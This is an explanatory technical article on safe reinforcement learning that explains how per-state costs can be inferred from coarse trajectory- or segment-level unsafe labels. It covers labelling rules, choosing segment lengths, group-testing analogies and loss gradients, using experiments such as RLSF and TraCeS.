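# Assigning blame to individual states from trajectory-level and segment-level unsafe labels

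## What an unsafe label on a trajectory says and leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act. At each time step, the agent is in a situation, called its state, and picks an action. The environment then moves the agent to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent picks actions by a rule called the policy, which training adjusts to collect as much reward as possible. A complete run is a trajectory, and a contiguous part of a trajectory is a segment. Whether a situation is safe often depends on what the agent does in it, so "state" here includes the action as well. For example, driving fast past a pedestrian and braking for the same pedestrian are two different states.

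Reward is an awkward place to put safety. An engineer who subtracts points for dangerous driving has to decide how many minutes of delay a near-collision is worth, and a policy that earns enough elsewhere can still come out ahead while driving dangerously. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the two concerns apart. It adds a cost function, which gives each state a penalty (here usually 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one), and it puts a limit on the total. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, write the problem as

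$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le d,$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory that the policy $\pi$ produces, $R(\tau)$ and $C(\tau)$ are its total reward and total cost, and $d$ is the limit. A common way to solve it is to maximise $R(\tau) - \lambda C(\tau)$ on average. The number $\lambda$ acts as a price on cost: training raises it while the policy is over the limit and lowers it when there is room to spare.

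All of this requires a cost function, which is hard to write by hand. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose cost function would have to cover aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes and account for every other road user in the scene. The cost also depends on context. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) notes that leaving the lane at low speed to avoid a pothole may be acceptable, while the same deviation at high speed on a clear road is not. People can often judge such behaviour on sight even when they could not write down a cost function for it, so researchers collect these judgments and try to recover the function from them. But a judgment usually covers a long stretch of behaviour, and the cost function needs a value for each state.

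### Why the labels are coarse and the costs are not

Coarse labels take little effort to collect. Gelo and colleagues call step-by-step annotation by experts intractable at scale, and a single run in the simulated walking tasks that Low and colleagues use lasts 1,000 steps. Some coarse labels are available without anyone requesting them. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) mentions vehicle accidents and the toxic chatbot replies that users report.

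The closest measurement of the difference in labelling time comes from a neighbouring field, the labelling of actions in video. *SF-Net* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) timed four trained annotators on 93 minutes of kitchen footage. Per minute of video, they needed 45 seconds to list the actions that occurred, 50 seconds to mark one frame inside each action, and 300 seconds to mark where each action began and ended. Marking roughly when a trajectory becomes unsafe may therefore take little longer than labelling the whole trajectory, which is a reason to hesitate before settling for the coarsest label. But kitchen actions are easy to recognise in a single frame, and the moment when driving becomes dangerous may not be.

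The constraint above concerns only total cost, so the need for a cost per state is not obvious. If every unsafe run has a cost of 1 only at its last step, its total is the same as if that cost were placed at the step responsible. Gelo and colleagues show that moving cost within a run without changing its total also leaves the best policy unchanged. But a single late cost makes learning harder. Most constrained algorithms train a cost critic, a model that predicts how much cost lies ahead of a given state. A single late cost per run gives the critic almost no information about earlier steps. In a highway-driving simulation, the critic that Gelo and colleagues trained this way predicted nearly zero cost everywhere except at the end point, even in states already dangerously close to another car. When they spread the cost over the earlier steps, the resulting policies committed fewer violations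 with no significant loss of reward. Their labels were more informative than a bare "unsafe", because an automated monitor had cut each run at its first unsafe step.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps in a run are to blame for its outcome. Its difficulty depends first on what the labeller meant by the label.

### Two labelling rules

Under the any-unsafe-state rule, a segment is unsafe if at least one of its states is unsafe. Chirra and colleagues use this rule. Their evaluator first watches a whole trajectory, then goes through it in segments of fixed length and marks a segment unsafe if the agent enters an unsafe state at any point within it. For a segment with states $s_1, \dots, s_k$ and a cost function $c$ with values 0 and 1,

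$$\text{unsafe} \iff \max_{t}\ c(s_t) = 1.$$

A safe label carries much more information than an unsafe one. A safe label means that every state in the segment is safe, while an unsafe label means only that at least one state is unsafe, without identifying which one or how many. For example, there are 1,024 ways to divide a segment of ten states into safe and unsafe. A safe label rules out all but one of them, while an unsafe label rules out only the one in which every state is safe.

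If the labeller makes no mistakes, an unsafe state never appears in a segment labelled safe. A safe state can appear in a segment with either label, and it is called innocent when the segment is unsafe. Safe labels therefore provide most of the evidence that innocent states are safe, so a collection of only unsafe runs, however large, would be a poor basis for learning costs. A mistaken safe label also does more damage than a mistaken unsafe one, at least for a method that takes labels at face value, because it rules out an unsafe state entirely, while a mistaken unsafe label only makes safe states more suspect. Chirra and colleagues' labels had no such mistakes because a script with access to the true costs produced them.

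The cumulative-limit rule works differently. Here a trajectory is unsafe once its total cost passes a limit $b$:

$$\text{unsafe} \iff \sum_{t} c(s_t) > b.$$

*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines safe trajectories in this way. So do the benchmarks on which Low and colleagues test TraCeS, their method for learning the blame of each step from such labels. In those benchmarks each step costs 0 or 1 and the limit is 25, so a run with twenty costly steps counts as safe. A safe label no longer shows that any particular state was safe, only that at most 25 steps were costly. An unsafe label implies at least 26 costly steps, and it would be odd to single out any one of them, even the 26th, because they all add the same amount to the total.

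When the limit is zero, the two rules are the same, because a single unsafe state is enough for an unsafe label. For any higher limit, a method built for one rule will misinterpret labels that follow the other. For example, an algorithm that assumes the any-unsafe-state rule would classify all twenty costly steps in the run above as harmless.

The limit inside the labelling rule determines what a label means, while the limit $d$ that the trained policy has to respect is a decision about how much risk to accept. For example, in some of their navigation tasks, Chirra and colleagues label every state as safe or unsafe and then train a policy whose total cost may reach 40.

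Low and colleagues also use prefix labels, which record at checkpoints along the run whether a violation has occurred since the start. They assume that a violation is irreversible, so every prefix that extends an unsafe one is also unsafe. If the prefix up to step 20 is safe and the prefix up to step 40 is unsafe, the violation happened somewhere in steps 21 to 40. Labels on longer prefixes add no information, since they would be unsafe whatever the agent did after step 40. With separate segment labels under the any-unsafe-state rule, a safe label on steps 41 to 60 would still show that those twenty states are safe.

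### How the instruction fixes the rule

Labellers can follow different rules for what counts as "unsafe", and the label doesn't show which rule they used. If a robot brushes a door frame once in a ten-minute run, one person may mark the run unsafe because they count any contact as unsafe, while another may mark it safe because the run was fine overall. Both judgments are sensible, but they answer different questions.

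Chirra and colleagues chose the any-unsafe-state rule because they think human evaluators would label less consistently if told to count unsafe states or use their own judgment. They base this on earlier work on human feedback and do not test it.

A study of preferences gives better evidence that instructions matter. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people a simple delivery game and then asked them to choose between pairs of short paths. They trained one group to compare the paths by the sum of rewards along each, and a second group by regret, meaning how far each path fell short of the best possible play. A control group got no rule. Each group had ten people, and each person judged 50 pairs. Both trained groups followed their assigned rule significantly more closely than the control group did. Changing only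 the wording of the question also helped, though the effect was significant only for some rules and settings.

In another of their experiments, people learned a rule in one game and then applied it in a second. The simple sum of rewards carried over, but the more demanding regret rule did not, perhaps because participants were tired. They were choosing between paths, not labelling them unsafe, so the result applies here only by analogy. Still, it favours a rule that labellers can apply without arithmetic, such as "Did anything unsafe happen?" A rule such as "Did the total harm exceed 25?" would require arithmetic unless a machine kept the count.

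A vague instruction can introduce consistent errors into the labels as well as random ones. Random errors average out as labels accumulate, but if a labeller consistently forgives brief lapses, the learned cost function will tend to treat the states where they occur as safe, and more labels of the same kind will reinforce the error. The labeller's rule can also change over time. Low and colleagues mention operators who become stricter as a project goes on, so the same behaviour could be labelled safe early on and unsafe later. Their own small study with a human annotator used a more precise instruction. The annotator watched a simulated running robot and marked a run as a violation if the robot fell within 150 steps. Even this rule leaves out information, since a robot that totters for 150 steps without falling gets the same label as one that runs smoothly.

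### Bags and instances

Machine learning researchers studied this kind of problem, called multiple-instance learning, long before anyone applied it to safety. In *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997) wanted to predict whether a molecule would work as a drug. A molecule can twist into many shapes, and it is active if at least one of them fits the binding site on its target. The laboratory result labels the whole molecule but doesn't identify which shape bound to the target. In multiple-instance learning, the single items are called instances, and the labeled groups are called bags. Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) define a bag as positive if at least one of its instances is positive, and negative only if all of them are negative. The any-unsafe-state rule is the same rule, with segments as bags, states as instances and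 "unsafe" as the positive label.

In the founding paper, an algorithm that tried to identify the shapes responsible for a molecule's musk smell was right 89% of the time in predicting which molecules smell of musk. Algorithms that ignored the ambiguity about which shapes were responsible did very poorly. RLSF, the algorithm of Chirra and colleagues, nevertheless starts by giving every state the label of its segment.

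Multiple-instance learning does not fit trajectories perfectly. The standard formulation, as Burnwal and colleagues present it, treats the instances in a bag as unordered and independent, but the states of a trajectory come in sequence and each one affects the next. The cumulative-limit rule falls outside the standard definition because one costly state is not enough to make a run unsafe. The terms can also mislead, because Burnwal and colleagues learn a cost for each state but their bags contain whole trajectories rather than individual states.

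### One hundred runs of a robot

For example, a robot travels from its dock to a goal 100 times, by three routes. A labeller watches each run from start to finish and labels it unsafe if it includes any unsafe state. The only unsafe state is the wet floor.

| Route | Runs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Dock, Ramp, Wet floor, Goal | 45 | unsafe |
| Dock, Ramp, Hall, Goal | 20 | safe |
| Dock, Corridor, Hall, Goal | 35 | safe |

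The learning algorithm receives the routes and the labels, but not the fact about the wet floor, and must work out which states to blame. Dock, Ramp, Wet floor and Goal appear in all 45 unsafe runs. Dock and Goal also appear in every safe run, which is evidence that they are not to blame. Ramp is harmless too, but it is harder to rule out because the robot crosses it in every unsafe run and only 20 safe ones.

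In constrained reinforcement learning, the cost critic accounts for how often Ramp leads to the wet floor. It predicts the cost ahead of each state, so it will predict a high cost at Ramp for as long as the policy tends to turn towards the wet floor afterwards. Assigning a cost to Ramp itself would penalise the 20 runs that crossed the ramp and went on safely through the hall, and it could push the robot into the corridor unnecessarily.

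Whether the ramp could be to blame also depends on the labelling rule. Suppose the labeller used the cumulative-limit rule with a limit of 1, and Ramp and Wet floor each had a cost of 1. The three routes would then have total costs of 2, 1 and 0, and all 100 labels would be the same as in the table. The labels are therefore compatible with blaming the ramp under the cumulative-limit rule, but under the any-unsafe-state rule, the 20 safe runs across the ramp show that it is not unsafe.

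## Choosing how long a labelled segment should be

If the labeller cuts each of the robot's 100 runs in half and labels the halves separately, the ramp no longer looks unsafe. The 45 runs over the wet floor become 45 safe halves (Dock, Ramp) and 45 unsafe ones (Wet floor, Goal). The other 55 runs become 110 safe halves.

| State | Whole runs: unsafe / safe | Half runs: unsafe / safe |
|---|---|---|
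| Dock | 45 / 55 | 0 / 100 |
| Ramp | 45 / 20 | 0 / 65 |
| Corridor | 0 / 35 | 0 / 35 |
| Wet floor | 45 / 0 | 45 / 0 |
| Hall | 0 / 55 | 0 / 55 |
| Goal | 45 / 55 | 45 / 55 |

This takes 200 labels instead of 100, although the labeller watches the robot for no longer. Spending the extra 100 labels on more whole runs would not have had the same effect, because Ramp would then appear in about 90 unsafe runs and 40 safe ones, the same proportion as before. If the labeller made no mistakes in the 20 safe whole runs that contain Ramp, strictly applying the any-unsafe-state rule to them could already show that Ramp is safe, but after the cut a simple count is enough to show it.

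The split doesn't reduce the blame on Goal, because Goal is in the same half as the wet floor. The position of the cut also matters. A cut straight after Dock would have left Ramp in the same segment as the wet floor. Fixed-length segments have this weakness because their boundaries depend only on elapsed time, and a violation can fall anywhere between them. Shifting the boundaries from run to run would at least group each state with different neighbouring states.

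### How much information one label carries

Suppose that each step is unsafe with probability $q$, independently of the others. A segment of $k$ steps is then safe with probability $P = (1-q)^k$. The information in its label, measured in bits, is

$$H = -P\log_2 P - (1-P)\log_2(1-P).$$

A label that is easy to predict carries little information. The maximum is one bit, when safe and unsafe are equally likely. Setting $P$ to one half gives the most informative length:

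$$k = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{0.69}{q}.$$

If one step in a hundred is unsafe, this comes to 69 steps.

| Segment length | Chance that it is safe | Bits per label | Bits per 1,000 steps watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.081 | 81 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.455 | 45 |
| 69 | 50% | 1.000 | 14 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.057 | 0.1 |

When segments are 500 steps long, nearly every label is "unsafe", so the labels carry almost no information. When segments are one step long, nearly every label is "safe", but there are so many labels that together they carry the most information. The number of bits per step watched falls with each row of the table as segments get longer, because the labels of two short segments determine the label of the two joined together, but not the other way round.

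The best length therefore depends on whether labels or viewing time are scarcer. Suppose that opening a clip and reaching a decision takes the labeller as much effort as watching $a$ more steps, whatever the clip's length. The best length $k$ then maximises $H/(a+k)$. With $q = 0.01$, it is one step if $a$ is zero, about 21 steps if $a$ is 20, and about 41 if $a$ is 100. It approaches 69 steps as $a$ grows but never exceeds that, so on these assumptions the longest segment worth using is $0.69/q$ steps.

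### Lessons from pooled blood tests

*Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) traces the theory behind this calculation to Robert Dorfman, who in 1943 proposed a cheaper way to screen American conscripts for syphilis. A laboratory mixes blood from several soldiers and tests the mixture. A negative result clears all of them, and after a positive result the laboratory tests each soldier separately. The mixture is positive if at least one soldier is infected, just as a segment is unsafe under the any-unsafe-state rule if at least one of its states is unsafe.

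Each label gives at most one bit of information, so classifying every step takes, on average, at least as many labels as there are bits of uncertainty about the steps. For 1,000 steps with $q = 0.01$, that minimum is 81 labels, and a labeller can get very close to it by going back over the unsafe segments. The averages below follow from Aldridge and colleagues' formulas and assume that the labeller makes no mistakes.

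| Procedure for 1,000 steps | Labels | Steps watched, including repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Label every step | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Dorfman: label segments of 10, then every step of the unsafe ones | 196 | 1,096 |
| Splitting: label segments of 64, then repeatedly halve the unsafe ones | 81 | about 2,000 |

In the splitting procedure, a labeller who finds an unsafe segment then labels its first half. If that half is safe, the violation must be in the other half, which needs no label. Repeated halving narrows 64 steps to one unsafe step with six more labels. Any steps still unclassified go into the next segment.

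The best segment length depends on what happens after an "unsafe" label. Dorfman's procedure then labels every step in the segment separately, so it works best with segments of about 10 steps, far fewer than 69. Splitting works well with long segments, but it doubles the amount of viewing, and one wrong answer sends the rest of the search to the wrong half.

When more than about 38% of steps are unsafe, a label on two steps carries less information than a label on one, and Aldridge and colleagues report that no pooling procedure then beats testing items one at a time. If the plan is fixed in advance, with no second look at unsafe segments, and a constant fraction of items is defective, however small, then no plan with fewer tests than items can bring the chance of an error towards zero.

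This does not rule out learning costs from one pass of segment labels, because states recur, so steps, unlike soldiers, are not all separate items. Ramp is a single item that appears in 65 of the robot's runs, and a learned cost function also generalizes from one state to similar ones. A closer match in group testing is the search for a faulty machine in a computer network. An engineer sends packets along different paths and notes which ones arrive, so every test has to be a path through the network. The robot's runs are also paths, so the labeller cannot test an arbitrary set of states.

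Bits per label are therefore only a rough guide to how well a set of labels assigns blame. The robot's whole runs were unsafe 45% of the time, so each label carried 0.99 bits, almost the maximum. But a simple count of these labels still led to blaming Ramp, because Ramp and the wet floor so often appeared in the same run.

### Clustered violations and safer policies

Unsafe steps rarely occur independently. A car that follows too closely usually does so for many steps in a row. If 1% of steps are still unsafe but come in bursts of 20, a burst begins about once in 2,000 steps. The most informative segment is then about 1,370 steps long, compared with 69 when unsafe steps are independent, and the uncertainty about which of 1,000 steps are unsafe drops from 81 bits to about 6.

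The number of bursts now matters more than the number of unsafe steps. Aldridge and colleagues describe the same effect in epidemics. If whole households always fall ill together, the number of tests needed depends on how many households are infected, not how many people. Clustering also weakens the case for very short segments, because neighbouring single-step labels mostly repeat each other. If each burst lasts 20 steps, labelling every tenth step would find every burst.

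A labeller can use this result without knowing $q$ or the length of the bursts. If well over half of the segments are unsafe, they are too long. If nearly all are safe, longer segments would give more information per label, though less per step watched.

The best length also changes during training. If violations are independent, it is about 7 steps for a policy that is unsafe 10% of the time, 69 steps at 1%, and 693 steps at 0.1%. Segments sized for the early policy will later produce mostly uninformative "safe" labels. If the length is chosen for the final policy instead, almost all labels will be "unsafe" at the start. Lengthening the segments as the violation rate falls would avoid both problems.

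### Finding the first violation by bisection

Prefix labels allow a quicker search when the aim is only to find where a run first became unsafe. If a violation can't be undone, the labels along a run change from safe to unsafe at most once, so the labeller can find the change by bisection. In a run of 1,000 steps, the first label covers the prefix up to step 500. If that prefix is unsafe, the next label covers the prefix up to step 250, and if it is safe, the next covers the prefix up to step 750. Each label halves the remaining range. Ten labels are enough, because they can distinguish 1,024 possibilities and there are only 1,001, including a run with no violation.

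Labelling a run at fixed checkpoints every 20 steps takes 50 labels to place the first violation within a 20-step window, while bisection takes six.

Bisection saves less work when a person has to watch video. The labeller watches 500 steps for the first answer, 250 for the second, and so on, or about 1,000 in total. Someone who plays the run once and stops at the first violation watches no more than that and gives only one response. Bisection is more useful when each verdict takes a lot of work, for example if an expert has to justify it in writing.

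The labelling rule also affects what bisection finds. Under the any-unsafe-state rule, bisection finds the first unsafe state but no later ones. Under the cumulative-limit rule, it finds the step where the total cost passed the limit, and that step may be no worse than the costly steps before it.

### Whole episodes or single steps in RLSF

Chirra and colleagues used only the longest and shortest possible segments in the main experiments with their algorithm, RLSF. Each label covered a whole episode, meaning a complete run of the simulation, in seven tasks and a single step in the other seven. The last column of the table is the average number of runs labelled multiplied by the number of segments in a full-length run.

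| Tasks | What is unsafe | Steps per run | Segment length | Runs labelled | Labels, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (two robots) | Leaving a permitted strip | 500 | 500 | 890–1,063 | 890–1,063 |
| Biased Pendulum, Blocked Swimmer | Entering a forbidden area | 1,000 | 1,000 | 647–3,939 | 647–3,939 |
| HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d | Moving too fast | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,925–4,170 | 1,925–4,170 |
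| Goal and Push (two robots each) | Hitting obstacles | 1,000 | 1 | 3,368–7,892 | 3.4–7.9 million |
| Driver (three scenarios) | Speeding, crowding other cars, leaving the road or reversing | 100 | 1 | 2,912–6,242 | 290,000–620,000 |

A script supplied several million labels for Goal and Push, which no team of people could do. The results on these tasks therefore show how well RLSF works with complete information about each step, not with coarse feedback.

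The reason for using single steps in the Driver tasks agrees with the theory above. An untrained policy drove so badly that any long segment would have been unsafe, so the labels would have carried no information. In Goal and Push, the obstacles are small and the robot touches them only briefly, so Chirra and colleagues judged that the method needed finer feedback. More generally, they recommend shorter segments when runs are long and violations sparse. By contrast, the formula $0.69/q$ gives longer segments when violations are rarer.

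The disagreement arises because the formula measures how much information a label contains, while RLSF starts by giving every state the label of its segment. With $q = 0.01$ and segments of 69 steps, an unsafe segment contains 1.4 unsafe states on average, so about 98% of its states are safe. In segments of 10 steps, the figure is about 90%. Copying the label to every state therefore causes more errors as segments grow, even while each label becomes more informative. Long segments can be more useful to a method that assumes only that an unsafe segment contains at least one unsafe state.

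Chirra and colleagues' segment-length experiment fits this explanation. With feedback over long segments, RLSF overestimated costs considerably more in Point Goal than in Point Circle, and its performance in Point Goal dropped significantly. In Point Circle, the robot is unsafe anywhere outside the strip, and this large region is easy to tell apart from the rest. In Point Goal, a few brief contacts would cause 1,000 steps of mostly ordinary movement to be labelled unsafe.

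Still, Point Goal probably did not need a label for every step. A policy trained there with the true costs had an average cost of 34 over 1,000 steps, within the limit of 40. At that rate, almost every episode would be labelled "unsafe" even under an acceptable policy, which is a good reason to avoid whole-episode labels. But the formula gives a segment length of about 20 steps, or more if the contacts come in bursts, and 20-step segments would need 50 labels per episode instead of 1,000.

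The same calculation supports labelling whole episodes in some of the other tasks. The final HalfCheetah policy was unsafe in 0.06% of steps, so the formula gives a segment length of about 1,155 steps, close to the 1,000 that Chirra and colleagues used. In Point Circle, the final policy was unsafe in 1.9% of steps, so the formula gives only 36 steps, compared with the 500 they used. However, the steps spent outside the strip are probably clustered together, which would favour a longer segment.

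### Labels every 20, 40 or 100 steps in TraCeS

Low and colleagues tested intermediate spacings with TraCeS, which learns from prefix labels. They labelled 1,000 runs of four simulated walking or running robots and varied the distance between checkpoints. Each run lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the limit on total cost was again 25. The table gives the average reward and cost of the trained policies.

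| Robot | Every 20 steps: reward / cost | Every 40 steps: reward / cost | Every 100 steps: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,522 / 16.3 | 2,767 / 14.3 | 2,803 / 14.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,086 / 21.3 | 2,131 / 28.3 | 1,991 / 22.6 |
| Hopper | 1,426 / 18.0 | 1,505 / 24.5 | 1,502 / 26.3 |
| Walker2d | 1,657 / 22.6 | 1,398 / 29.6 | 1,380 / 28.0 |

Sparser labels affected Walker2d most, reducing its reward by about a sixth and pushing its average cost over the limit. Ant did slightly better on both measures with fewer labels. The costs of the other two robots are hard to interpret because they varied widely between repeated runs. HalfCheetah exceeded the limit at 40 steps but not at 100, which looks more like chance than an effect of spacing. Even for Walker2d, the rise in cost is smaller than the typical variation between runs, so the loss of reward is the more reliable result.

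Low and colleagues suggest that a good Walker2d policy has to operate close to the safety limit, so small errors in assigning blame change its behaviour, while an Ant policy can stay further from the limit. Sparser checkpoints also provide fewer comparisons between a safe prefix and a slightly longer unsafe one. These comparisons help separate the behaviour that caused a violation from behaviour that only came before it.

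The experiment used the same number of runs at every spacing, so longer spacings gave fewer labels. A full run had 50 labels at the shortest spacing (20 steps) and 10 at the longest (100 steps). The Walker2d result could therefore reflect fewer labels as much as wider gaps. Separating the two effects would take 5,000 runs at the 100-step spacing, to match the 50,000 labels available at 20 steps.

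Low and colleagues also tested giving each run a single label at the end, using 5,000 runs. Results on Ant were again good, with an average cost of 16.6. HalfCheetah reached 50.8, twice the limit, with a standard deviation larger than the average. In two shorter tasks with runs of 200 steps, one robot went slightly over the limit at 26.6 and the other stayed far below it at 6.2. These results are only loosely comparable with those from checkpoint labels, because this test had five times as many runs but far fewer labels.

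RLSF trained HalfCheetah successfully from about 4,100 whole-episode labels, so long segments alone do not explain the failure. The two experiments also used different algorithms and labelling rules. The RLSF experiment allowed no unsafe steps, so one safe label showed that every step in an episode of up to 1,000 steps was safe. When the limit is 25 unsafe steps, a safe label doesn't show that any particular step was safe, so one label per run gives the learner much less information.

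### What segment length asks of a person

The calculations so far assume that labels are equally accurate for segments of any length, which is unlikely with human labellers. RLSF's scripted labels provide no evidence about this, and the small human study by Low and colleagues provides little, because every clip was 150 steps long and the annotator looked only for a fall. With 100 labelled clips per repetition, the robot trained by TraCeS stayed upright in 67% of test runs, against 50% for RLSF, though each figure comes from only 30 runs. This suggests that people can give usable labels for 150-step clips when the violation is obvious.

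Labellers probably miss brief violations more often in long segments. Aldridge and colleagues mention a similar problem in blood tests on mixed samples, where too much healthy blood can dilute the signs of infection until the test no longer detects them. A missed violation produces a false "safe" label, which is the more damaging kind of mistake under the any-unsafe-state rule, and it wrongly clears more steps when the segment is long.

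Very short clips remove context. A single frame of a car near the centre line does not show whether the driver is drifting or avoiding a pothole. Chirra and colleagues avoid this problem by showing the evaluator the whole run first. The evaluator must therefore watch the run at least once whatever the segment length, so shorter segments mainly add to the number of decisions the evaluator has to make.

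A short pilot could measure these effects for a particular task. Several people would label the same runs at two or three segment lengths, and the researcher would record the time per label and check a sample of the labels against careful step-by-step judgments. The time per label gives a value for $a$ in the calculation above. The share of unsafe labels shows whether the segments are too long for the current policy, and the check shows how many violations people miss at each length.

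## Fitting the label exactly, and when the guilty state can be identified

A model that learns costs from segment labels estimates the probability $p$ that each state is safe, and training adjusts these estimates to fit the labels. Because the labels cover segments, the model needs a formula that combines the state estimates into one prediction per segment.

Under the any-unsafe-state rule, a segment is safe only if all its states are safe. If the model treats its doubts about different states as independent, the probability that a segment with states $s_1, \dots, s_k$ is safe is the product

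$$P = \prod_{t=1}^{k} p_t.$$

The exact likelihood scores the model by the probability it gave to the label that the labeller chose. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability:

$$L_{\text{safe}} = -\sum_{t}\log p_t, \qquad L_{\text{unsafe}} = -\log\Big(1-\prod_{t} p_t\Big).$$

Chirra and colleagues derive this loss for RLSF but train with a simpler one. Suppose that partway through training on the robot's runs, the model has $p = 0.9$ for Ramp, 0.2 for Wet floor and 1 for everything else. It then gives the route over the wet floor an 18% chance of being safe. An unsafe label on that route would add 0.20 to the loss, and a safe label would add 1.71.

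The independence assumption causes an error when a state recurs within a segment. If the robot stands for ten steps on one patch of floor with $p = 0.9$, the product is 0.35, but the patch is either safe or unsafe throughout, so the answer should be 0.9. Counting each distinct state once corrects this in a small world. In a simulation with continuous sensor readings, neighbouring steps are nearly identical but still distinct states, so the product tends to be too low for long segments.

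The cumulative-limit rule also has an exact likelihood, but it isn't a single product. To compute it, the learner goes through the segment and, at each step, updates the probability of each possible number of costly steps so far. This requires knowing the limit. If the limit is 25, the learner tracks 26 probabilities.

### How an unsafe label divides the blame

After an unsafe label, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular state was unsafe. An unsafe state always makes the segment unsafe, so the probability that both are unsafe is simply $1-p_t$. Dividing by the probability of an unsafe label gives the posterior blame:

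$$r_t = \frac{1-p_t}{1-\prod_s p_s}.$$

| State | $p$ | Blame before the label | Blame after an unsafe label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Wet floor | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Goal | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1.10 because Ramp and Wet floor could both be unsafe. The sum is the model's updated expected number of unsafe states in the segment.

Posterior blame also determines how training changes the model. A neural network usually outputs a number $z$, called the logit, which can take any value and which the formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts into a probability. For an unsafe segment, the gradient of the exact loss is

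$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = r_t - (1-p_t),$$

which is the blame after the label minus the blame before it. The same formula holds for a safe segment, where the blame afterwards is zero. Each training step moves the logits against the gradient, so a state's $p$ falls if the label increased its blame and rises if the label reduced it.

In the robot's case, each unsafe run pushes Ramp's logit down by 0.022 and Wet floor's by 0.176, while each safe run over the ramp pushes Ramp's logit up by 0.1. Across all 100 runs, the pushes on Ramp add up to about 1.0 towards unsafe and 2.0 towards safe, so its $p$ rises. Simply counting labels wrongly puts the blame on Ramp, because the count doesn't reflect that the wet floor already explains the unsafe runs. The exact loss on these labels is zero only when $p = 0$ for Wet floor and $p = 1$ for every other state.

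### Gradients that vanish or explode

Chirra and colleagues decided against training with the exact loss because the product collapses towards 0 in long segments, which they say makes the gradients unstable. The gradient with respect to $p_t$ itself shows what can go wrong:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{unsafe}}}{\partial p_t} = \frac{\prod_{s\neq t}p_s}{1-\prod_s p_s}.$$

The table gives its value for an unsafe segment of 500 steps in which every state has the same $p$.

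| $p$ of every state | Predicted chance that the segment is safe | Gradient in $p$, per state | Gradient in the logit, per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $3\times10^{-151}$ | $6\times10^{-151}$ | $1.5\times10^{-151}$ |
| 0.99 | 0.7% | 0.007 | 0.00007 |
| 0.999 | 61% | 1.5 | 0.0015 |
| 0.999999 | 99.95% | 2,000 | 0.0020 |

In the last row, the model is almost certain that the segment is safe, but the segment is labeled unsafe, so the gradient with respect to $p$ becomes very large. The gradient with respect to the logit has an extra factor of $p_t(1-p_t)$, which is tiny at the same point and cancels this growth. The logit gradients of all the states in an unsafe segment never add up to more than 1.

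Rounding can still make the loss infinite. The 32-bit numbers common in machine learning cannot represent a value between about 0.99999994 and 1, and if every $p$ rounds to 1, the computer takes the logarithm of zero. Calculating with log-probabilities throughout avoids this.

The logit doesn't help with the vanishing gradient in the first row. An untrained network typically gives every state a $p$ near 0.5, so the expected number of unsafe states in a segment of 500 is about 250. The network therefore already predicts an unsafe label, and the loss is almost zero. The gradient is so small that it rounds to exactly zero in 32-bit floating point.

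Safe segments still have a strong effect at this stage, because their logit gradient is 0.5 in size for every state. They raise $p$ for all states until unsafe labels start to have an effect. When every $p$ has reached 0.999, the total logit gradient over a 500-step segment is 0.5 in size if the segment is safe and 0.77 if it is unsafe. But if the data contain few or no safe segments, training barely starts.

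A simple remedy is to start the network with a high $p$. If every state starts at 0.9986 (a logit of about 6.6), a 500-step segment has an even chance of being safe, and labels of both kinds affect the model from the first step.

Chirra and colleagues tested the exact loss by taking a few training steps with whole-trajectory labels and recording the gradient norm, which measures the size of the gradient across all the network's parameters. The norm was large at first, then quickly vanished or exploded, while their simpler loss gave stable gradients. Both losses treat safe segments identically, so the difference must come from the unsafe ones. A product near 0 explains why the gradient vanishes, but the gradient can explode only if the product comes close to 1.

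A few steps with one implementation are not enough to show that the exact loss cannot be trained. Low and colleagues later trained a product of the same form on runs of up to 1,000 steps by summing logarithms and keeping each one above −7. However, most of their labels covered prefixes, and their factors also depended on earlier steps.

### What the labels can settle

Even a perfect fit does not guarantee the right costs, because several sets of costs may fit the same labels. Suppose there are finitely many states, each always safe or always unsafe, and the labeller makes no mistakes. Then every state in a safe segment is safe, and a state in an unsafe segment must be unsafe if every other state in it also appears in a safe segment. The labels do not determine whether any of the remaining states are safe.

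No method can determine from the labels alone whether an undetermined state is safe. Declaring every uncleared state unsafe always fits the labels. If one undetermined state is then changed to safe, the assignment still fits, because every unsafe segment containing that state also contains another uncleared state that explains the label.

| State | All 100 runs | Without the 20 safe runs over the ramp |
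|---|---|---|
| Dock, Corridor, Hall, Goal | cleared | cleared |
| Ramp | cleared | undetermined |
| Wet floor | convicted | undetermined |

Without those 20 runs, the ramp, the wet floor or both could be to blame. Another thousand unsafe runs by the same route would not help, but one safe run across the ramp and through the hall would settle whether each state is to blame. A policy that has already learned to avoid the ramp is unlikely to produce that run. Labelling half runs would also settle the question.

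The exact likelihood does not distinguish between the three explanations either. Its loss is zero whenever the product of the two $p$ values is zero, so the result depends on where training starts. If both states start at 0.5, their gradients are equal and the model blames both. If Ramp starts at 0.9 and Wet floor at 0.2, the model correctly puts most of the blame on Wet floor, but only because of those starting values.

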